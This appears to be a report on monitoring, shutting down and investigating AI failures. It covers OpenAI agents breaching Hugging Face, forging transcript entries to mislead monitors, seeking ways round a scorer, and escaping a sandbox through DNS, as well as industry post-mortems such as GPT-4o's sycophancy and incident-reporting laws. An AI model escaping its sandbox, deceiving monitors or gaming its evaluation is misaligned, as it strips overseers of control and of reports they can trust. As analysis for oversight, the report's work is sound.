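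On the control side, the customer safeguards were off, chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations, and the sandbox relied on a service with unknown flaws. OpenAI also reports weaknesses in how staff responded to and escalated early warnings. These findings about controls are the more useful ones for monitoring, because working escalation could have limited the incident whatever the agents' motives were, whereas a better-trained model would have made it less likely.

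The July attack was unusual in scale, but OpenAI's agents had behaved similarly before, which makes it hard to accept the company's description of the incident as "an outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. In May, agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in an unrelated workload. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that another agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, 54 days later. By late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

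### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI invited two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

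About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined because it might help the group. A few coordinators handed out work, and some agents risked ruining their own task to gather information for the rest.

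According to METR, the agents were looking for information about the automated scorer more than for answers to their tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the secret string that counts as proof of success. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to evade that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

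Agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, which matters for every monitor that reads trajectories. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such false entries. All the ones METR found were small, obvious tests, though more skilful forgeries would be harder to find. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its monitors ultimately read. This can be consistent with METR's finding if the monitors read a different record from the one METR received. If they read the same record, an agent could mislead them about its actions. The agents made no similar effort to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor that also read the chain of thought had a good chance of detecting the plan.

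The investigation was independent but narrow. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the evaluation. Their remit left out

- how well the safeguards worked
- how far the compromise extended
- how OpenAI investigated it, and whether its planned repairs would work
- the earlier incidents in training, and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

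METR did not check the advice of 27 June, the delay on 19 July or the search for remaining copies, and OpenAI is the only source for all three.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the redactions marked in the text. One of these covers how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which an outsider would need to know to judge the root causes. METR adds that it stands by its conclusions, though its drafting was influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators.

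Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. The model made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It had also taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but doubts that it would have noticed such lies.

### Would today's monitor have given a day's warning?

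OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had deployed by August would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some explicitly called it hacking. In a separate test, OpenAI found that its auto-review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

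However, the claim comes from replaying stored runs. Before reviewing them, OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitor's recall for these kinds of behaviour. OpenAI does not state how much of that tuning went into the deployed version. If much of it did, the result shows that the monitor can now recognise this attack, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a different one.

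The first data left Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert exactly one day earlier would also have come late, 52 hours after the agents reached the internet, which is when the guarantee failed. OpenAI gives no exact time for the alert, and "more than a day" could mean almost three days, in which case the monitor would have reacted quickly.

It also doesn't give a false-positive rate, which matters a great deal when every agent in the evaluation is trying to hack something. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If 20,000 of them kept to the rules and the monitor wrongly paged the security team for 1% of those, the team would have received 200 false pages, and the real one could easily have met the same response as the alert of 27 June.

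That alert came two weeks before the breach, which was ample time to act, but the people who received it let the run continue. An earlier alert helps only if it changes their decision. The new default of pausing may therefore help more than the better monitor, provided that staff follow it.

### The incident of 20 September

An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements, less than a month after OpenAI described them. An agent in a training run was supposed to use a stored copy of the web to find information about the writer of a blog post. When its searches failed, it probed the network, found a gap in the filtering of DNS (the system that translates website names into addresses) and used the gap to question a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent got an answer to a test question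 and then sent 18 more, asking in four of them for ways to reach the wider web.

Mediafax reports that the monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

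| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| From forbidden internet access to the alert that led to a stop | 11.5 days | About 15 minutes |
| From that alert to the stop | 5 hours 34 minutes | About 2.5 hours |

The July figure in the first row starts from the renewed access on 8 July. The comparison is rough because each column covers only one incident, but detection became about a thousand times faster, while stopping became only about twice as fast. The alert was probably of the most severe kind, since an agent had crossed a network boundary. If so, the new rule allowed 30 minutes, and staff took about five times as long. The automatic stop may also have slowed them, since people who expect software to act have a reason to wait. A drill would probably have exposed both problems.

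The good detection time also comes from a case that the monitor rated correctly. Mediafax reports that OpenAI later found other cases where agents had reached outside services through DNS, and that the monitor had not given all of them the expected severity. In some, an agent's failure to get the information it sought had counted as a sign that it had not got out, although its requests had already left the sandbox. By the same logic, if an agent sent a customer's record to the wrong address and nobody replied, the retailer would ignore it.

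In its safety case for the run, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false and the second was only partly true. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour". The agent did it anyway, so the usual explanation, a faulty reward signal, doesn't fit well.

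This time the pause was broad. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences again by attacking them. It added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access, and decided never to resume training the model from the affected run.

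Reinforcement learning and internal use of the leading models resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, with internet access barred for frontier training. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reports this from OpenAI's announcement of 23 October. (Singh dates the incident itself to 2 September, but Business Standard and Mediafax, which both draw on OpenAI's incident report, give 20 September.)

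During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes, a kind of probing it had recommended to others in August. Within weeks, they found several unknown flaws, which the company says it repaired before restarting. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

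On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the repairs.

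## What published post-mortems show about root causes

Stopping the system limits the damage, but the fault will return when it restarts unless someone has found it. With ordinary software, an engineer can often repeat the input, get the same error and trace it through the code, but a language model may answer the same question well the next time. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a traditional program throws an exception (an error signal) where it fails, while an agent can fail silently and end with a wrong or unsafe output.

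### Finding a cause when the output varies

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent how to use two cleaning products, and the agent leaves out the warning never to mix them. A reviewer confirms the violation on Tuesday. Since the previous week, the retailer has added an instruction to keep answers short and a search tool that fetches product pages.

Staff should save the evidence first, because it could soon change. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists three categories of information that investigators need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. In this case, that includes the whole trajectory, the exact model version, the system prompt, the settings, and the product pages as the agent received them.

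Staff then rerun the same conversation many times. If the agent leaves out the warning in 6% of runs, a single rerun will miss the failure 94% of the time, and it takes 49 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Searching random traffic would be much less effective, because at the rate G3 allows, staff would find about one dangerous answer in 100,000 sessions.

To isolate the cause, they run the conversation 200 times on each combination of the two changes:

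| Version | Runs without the warning, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 1 |
| New instruction only | 2 |
| New search tool only | 1 |
| Both changes | 12 |

If the changes had no effect, the new version would look this much worse than the old one by chance in only about 1 in 700 comparisons. Neither change does much harm alone, but the new tool happens to put the warning at the bottom of the page, and the short answers then leave it out.

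The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the increase in failures between the two changes by averaging what each adds over every possible order. The instruction adds 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate if it comes first and 5.5 if it comes second, so its share is 3. The search tool's share is 2.5. For the repair, it is more useful to know that reversing either change removes nearly all the failures.

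With ten changes there would be 1,024 combinations to test, so engineers usually remove changes from the current version one at a time, which they call ablation. That works in this example, but it fails when two changes each cause the same fault independently. The fault remains when either one is removed, so neither appears to be a cause.

Similar experiments can be run on a single trajectory. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent redo one step of a failed run many times, lets the run continue each time, and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its tests used artificial cases with known causes. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes a step, reruns everything after it, and checks whether the task now succeeds. A success shows that a better step at that point would have prevented the failure, but the original mistake may have come earlier. For example, if the agent misread an order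 number at step 2, carefully checking the number at step 9 would also have led to the correct result.

Both methods require more work than inferring a cause from the log, but *DoVer* (2025) treats a cause inferred that way as an untested hypothesis until a rerun confirms it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) supports this caution. In that paper, a judge model that read 102 failures attributed 97 of them to the agent's language model. Two judge models agreed with the reference labels hardly better than chance, scoring 0.10 and 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper's own method, which checks the path between the model and the tool, scored 0.77. The trajectory alone doesn't show what each component on that path received. If the retailer's agent correctly asks for a refund on order 0471 and a connector drops the zero, the wrong customer gets the money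 and the error appears to be the model's.

Before restarting, staff run the failed conversation through the repaired agent many times. By the rule of three, 200 runs without a failure put the failure rate below 1.5%, which is clearly better than 6%. Showing that the rate is no higher than the original 0.5% takes 600 such runs. Staff also replay ordinary sessions to check whether the repair broke anything else. The replay has to use stored tool results to avoid issuing the refunds again, but those results no longer apply once the repaired agent makes a different tool call.

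Staff still have to explain why no check caught the fault. In this example, each team had tested its change without the other's. The safety classifier looks for harmful text, so it did not flag a missing warning. Reversing the instruction would fix the agent but would not close either gap in the checks.

### Faults in the software around the model

An early and well-documented case broke a promise almost identical to G1. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and later found that the same bug might have exposed payment-related information, such as names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. This affected 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes how it happened:

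1. The server kept a pool of connections to a cache, a fast temporary store of user data, and reused each connection for many requests.
2. If a cancellation came after the server had sent a request but before it collected the reply, the reply stayed in the connection.
3. The next request on that connection, possibly for a different user, received the leftover reply.
4. This usually caused an error. Sometimes the reply was of the expected type, and one user saw another's data.

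The bug that leaked OpenAI users' cached data was in an open-source library. It became a serious problem at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when a change to OpenAI's server caused a sharp rise in cancelled requests. Reversing that change would have made the leaks rare again but left the bug in place. OpenAI had the library patched and added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it. The check is probably more valuable than the patch, since it should also prevent leaks caused by other bugs of this kind.

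In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised e-mails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even when customers had set a policy to exclude them. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft's first alert is dated 3 February. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft identified a "code issue" and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem, but the fix was still being rolled out on 19 February.

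A planted message could have revealed the fault earlier. Office 365 IT Pros tested the policy by sending a labelled e-mail about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about the project. The fix had arrived by then, and Copilot refused to disclose the content. Microsoft could run the same test every hour in every standard folder, just as the retailer can plant an invented order number to test G1.

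Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025 took longer to diagnose because they overlapped. Besides the routing error, a faulty setting made some models occasionally produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. The third fault, in the compiler that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes corrupted the step that picks the most probable next tokens.

The compiler fault shows how hard it is for engineers to know when they have found the root cause. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which then reached users. The bug came and went depending on which operations had run before and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic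 could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, which was sensible because doing so had little downside.

### Faults in the instructions

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had restored old instructions. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

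xAI ran ablations on the instructions to find the lines responsible. It blamed three lines, which told Grok to be unafraid of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way like a human. Together they made the bot continue any hatred already in the thread. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Deleting the old instructions when they went out of use would have prevented the incident, as deleting the unused trading function would have at Knight Capital.

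*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an outside account, emphasises a different change. Over the previous holiday weekend, xAI had updated Grok's public instructions to tell the bot not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Both changes may have contributed, but outsiders could not rerun Grok with and without the code that xAI blamed. This failure was the second of its kind in two months. In May, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes an explanation that blamed an unauthorised modification.

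The complaints about Anthropic's coding assistant in March and April 2026 are a better-documented recent case. Anthropic traced them to three sources: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug in handling idle sessions, and an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had lowered the default deliberately and later called this the wrong tradeoff, so no debugging tool would have identified it as a fault.

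The idle-session bug was harder to find. To save money and time, the software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once after an hour's pause. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again at every turn, so the assistant had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users saw it repeat itself and forget things. Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the problem at first, partly because of an unrelated internal experiment. A change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version.

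Anthropic then ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code changes to see whether it could have caught the bug. The reviewer found it when running on Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is a good way to investigate why a check failed, but it covered only one bug, which the engineers already understood, and Anthropic gives no false-positive rate. The company will give the reviewer access to more code, have more staff use the exact public version, and run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt.

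### Faults that came from training

An update that OpenAI released in April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

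A simple invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the older signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight w and the older signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

- honest answer: 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the honest answer until w exceeds one third, and flattery after that. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe any experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

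Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were its only evidence of a problem, and it released the update. It now includes such tests and has committed to blocking a launch over poor behaviour even when the metrics look good.

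*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more thorough investigation by OpenAI, though of a far more trivial fault. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Staff divided ChatGPT's traffic by the personality users had chosen and found that the "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other traffic.

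OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. The reward for a nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This explained why the model used these words in the Nerdy setting, but it used them in other settings too. As training progressed, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, which suggested that the habit had spread. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, and some of its training examples come from earlier models' output.

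OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It learned the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress it. The same delay would matter much more if the habit were dangerous. A flaw from training stays in every model that has already learned it, while a company can withdraw a faulty prompt within minutes.

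### The cases side by side

The times in this table start from the date of the faulty change if the company gave one. The Copilot times start from 21 January, but the fault may be older.

| Incident | Expectation broken | Who noticed first | Time to detection | Time to containment | Measure | Stated cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data exposure, March 2023 | Users cannot see each other's data | Not stated | Within about 9 hours | About 9 hours | Service off | Library bug that a server change made frequent | Patch, and a check that data match the user |
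| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | The model does not flatter users | Some testers before release, then users | About 3 days after release | 3 days to a prompt change, 5 to full rollback | Prompt change, then rollback | Training changes that combined badly | Sycophancy tests before release |
| Grok's abusive posts, July 2025 | No hate speech | Unclear; xAI mentions its own observation | The next morning | 16 hours | Bot's replies off | Old instructions back in use | Old code removed, new prompt published |
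| Claude's degraded answers, August–September 2025 | Equal quality on all hardware | Users | About 3 weeks for the first fault | 8 to 44 days | Rollbacks and a routing fix | Routing error, faulty setting, compiler bug | More sensitive tests, also in production |
| Copilot and confidential e-mails, early 2026 | Labelled e-mails stay out of Copilot | Customers | 13 days to the first alert | Fix still spreading after 29 days | Patch | "Code issue" | Configuration update |
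| Claude Code's decline, March–April 2026 | Steady quality | Users | Not stated for each fault | 4 to 34 days | Reversals and a bug fix | Lower reasoning default, session bug, prompt line | Broader tests, gradual releases |

Faults that anyone could recognise, such as another user's conversation title or a post praising Hitler, ended within hours. A slightly worse answer is harder to recognise as a fault because it could be due to chance. When users reported worse answers to Anthropic in early August 2025, the company at first could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback.

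Averages made the routing error harder to see. The error affected only 0.8% of requests at first. If the share of good answers among those requests fell from 95% to 60%, the overall share would drop by only 0.28 percentage points, which a noisy evaluation could easily miss. Yet about 30% of people who used Claude Code while the fault lasted had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. Counting affected users as well as affected requests would have shown a much larger problem.

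Similarly, if one of the retailer's 50 servers runs the agent without the safety text, the chart for the whole service will barely change. Separate charts for each server, model version and language would show the fault sooner, but each extra chart makes a false alarm more likely.

Containment often didn't depend on knowing the cause. OpenAI reduced the harm from the GPT-4o update with the prompt change, then reversed the update while it was still working out what had gone wrong. Microsoft identified the Copilot fault within hours but needed weeks to deliver the repair. Neither The Stack nor Office 365 IT Pros mentions any attempt to switch off Copilot's access to the two folders in the meantime. If that was technically possible, it would have restored the customers' policy much sooner.

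Several of the faults occurred only when a change exposed an old weakness. The library bug became dangerous when cancellations rose, and the compiler bug became dangerous when engineers removed a workaround. Either the weakness or the change could be called the "root cause". A useful post-mortem lists both, because another harmless-looking change could expose the same weakness.

After its 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, but six months later its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting. The old faults were in the infrastructure that runs the models and the new ones were in the coding product, so the earlier repairs may have worked as intended but not covered the new faults.

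### What the companies chose to publish

These six cases probably exaggerate how often users notice a fault before monitors do. Companies are under pressure to explain faults that users notice, but they seldom publish a post-mortem for one that a monitor catches in ten minutes. In Microsoft's much larger set of incidents, people rather than monitors detected 38% of those in generative AI services.

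Many visible failures get little explanation. When ChatGPT returned errors on 25 November 2026, OpenAI posted status updates but did not immediately explain the root cause, according to UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026). Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT was down* covers another short outage, and the status messages it quotes give no cause either. OpenAI may have explained either outage later.

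The company also chooses how to describe the fault. Microsoft's first alert about Copilot said the assistant was "improperly summarizing email messages", which could mean either a poor summary or a broken confidentiality policy. The Stack suggested this wording may be why the alert went largely unnoticed for two weeks. Microsoft later said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, since the messages were in the user's own folders, and it makes the fault less serious than a leak between customers. But the stated cause, a "code issue", explains almost nothing. Office 365 IT Pros asked whether the fault had always existed or came from a recent change, which customers would need to know to decide how far back to check.

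Public criticism may improve a company's account of an incident. OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, recalls calling it "relatively thin". OpenAI published a second within days, which he welcomed and compared to a good post-mortem of an outage. In it, OpenAI admits that it overrode its own testers' doubts. A company concerned only with its image would have left that admission out. Still, readers learned of those doubts only because OpenAI chose to mention them.

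As far as the six accounts show, nobody outside the companies audited them before publication. The stated causes vary in how believable they are. The 2023 account is the easiest to check because the faulty library is open source, so any engineer can study the bug. The GPT-4o account depends on training data and reward weights that only OpenAI has. An auditor could test the Grok account by rerunning the same posts with and without the restored instructions, and then with and without the holiday-weekend change, if xAI has kept the old versions.

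## Laws on monitoring, shutdown and incident reporting

The companies behind the six post-mortems decided for themselves what to monitor, when to stop and what to publish. A law can take some of those decisions away by requiring companies to monitor a system in use, to be able to stop it, or to report incidents to an authority. Existing laws rarely require all three for the same system, and they require almost none of them for the retailer's agent.

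### The duty to watch

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most explicit monitoring duties, but mainly for "high-risk" systems. Article 72 requires the provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and to keep its logs for at least six months. Six months of logs would have been enough to investigate Anthropic's attacks on real systems, which went unnoticed for about three months, but would not have covered all eleven months in which its contractors' chats had no working classifier.

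The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and a list of uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Answering questions and issuing refunds are not on the list. If the retailer let its agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would probably be assessing creditworthiness, which is a listed use.

The Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Article 72 and the reporting duty in Article 73 depend on the high-risk classification, so in practice they are delayed too.

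Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce risks that could affect the whole EU, and keep track of serious incidents, regardless of how the models are used. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, holds developers to their own safety plans. A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earns over $500 million a year must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and serious incidents, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for not following it. Any safety guarantee in the framework is therefore legally binding, which gives the company a reason to promise little or to word its promises vaguely. New York's RAISE Act will take the same approach from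 1 January 2027.

In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends monitoring AI systems in production. The framework is voluntary, and any organisation can use it.

### The duty to be able to stop

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to ignore or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

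Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use of a high-risk system and inform both the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. Under Article 20, a provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall its system if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements.

Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. This gives the EU a form of government shutdown power, even though the Act does not require a stop button for these models. The power suits a slow investigation better than an attack in progress.

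Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a kill switch. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Trading firms have had a similar legal duty for years.

NIST's framework recommends that organisations assign responsibility for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. This doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, so if the retailer followed the advice, one unapproved refund would be reason enough to use the kill switch.

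### The duty to report

Providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The Code sets deadlines for what the article requires "without undue delay." In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill still in committee, would add a federal reporting duty to those imposed by states.

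| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | National market surveillance authority | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Same | A death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| Same | Any other serious incident | 15 days | Same | Same |
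| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | Serious incident | Without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office | Voluntary, in use |
| Same | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| Same | A death | 10 days | Same | Same |
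| Same | Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same | Same |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| Same | Critical safety incident with imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | In force |
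| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered incident | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Bill in committee |

The deadlines are hard to compare because they run from different moments. California's runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and the Code's from when the developer learns that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face attack, the developer learned this on 20 July, nine days after the first breach, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. A company that monitors badly therefore has a later deadline, and has nothing to report if it never learns of the incident.

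The Code also calls for an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. This gives investigators time to find a root cause after sending the first warning. Article 73 likewise allows an incomplete first report. During its investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. It can still switch the system off at once, but it should keep a copy of the faulty version before repairing anything.

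### Harm, or only a broken promise

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which is the only one of these outcomes that can happen without visible damage.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower in some respects. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

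A rival federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), repeats these categories almost word for word but drops the condition of death or injury, so developers would have to report any loss of control or unauthorised access to the weights. The bill's list of definitions doesn't include loss of control, so developers would have to guess how minor a loss of control counts.

Suppose the retailer operates in both Europe and the United States and breaks each of its four promises once:

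- G1 (another customer's record): it probably has to notify a European data protection authority within 72 hours, even if the stranger who saw the record did nothing with it.
- G2 (the unapproved $340 credit): none of the rules in the table requires a report.
- G3 (too many dangerous answers): no report is due if nobody followed the advice. If someone died, the duty would most likely fall on the provider of the underlying model, since the retailer's agent isn't a high-risk system.
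- G4 (the classifier stopped running): no report is due, although this failure could hide all the others.

Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a framework that would have AI developers promptly report failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This duty might cover failures like the last one when they happen at AI developers. Such a rule would need a threshold. If the retailer had to report every dangerous answer, it would send about 3,650 reports a year even while keeping its promise under G3. A classifier being off for a day is a much better trigger, because it is rare, easy to verify and useful to know about before anyone gets hurt.

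### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it

- operates such a system, or a system that incorporates one
- offers the technology to others through a programming interface, hosted service or similar means
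- earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates.

All three conditions must hold, and personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The retailer would almost certainly not be covered, but its model provider probably would be.

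CISA would also have 90 days to write rules that require each covered company to be able to do four things:

1. stop inference, so that the model no longer processes requests
2. end users' access to the model
3. suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk of a covered incident or breaks the law or the terms of service
4. shut the technology down.

For graduated measures, the department must only *consider* requiring a framework that matches the response to the severity and urgency of the risk. The bill's examples are slowing the model down (throttling), restricting users' access or computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the model, shutting it down, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill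 to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists the ability to throttle a system among the bill's requirements, but the bill includes throttling only among the measures the department must consider.

Covered companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The definition has four parts:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
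- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires harm. The third resembles a broken safety guarantee, but the bill doesn't require companies to look for one. A company with a good monitor will find more incidents and risk more orders than a company with no monitor for its model to evade. A duty to monitor, like the one in Article 72, would remove much of the advantage of not monitoring.

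The reports would not be public either, because the bill exempts companies' non-public information from freedom-of-information laws. That may make companies more candid with the department, but other developers would learn little from the failures.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving the order. The company would carry out the order itself. The Department of Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

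The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records and confirm that it had carried out the order. It would also have to tell operators and users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them. The retailer might receive that notice after its agent had stopped. The department would then verify compliance through audits, operating data, on-site inspections or other forensic reviews.

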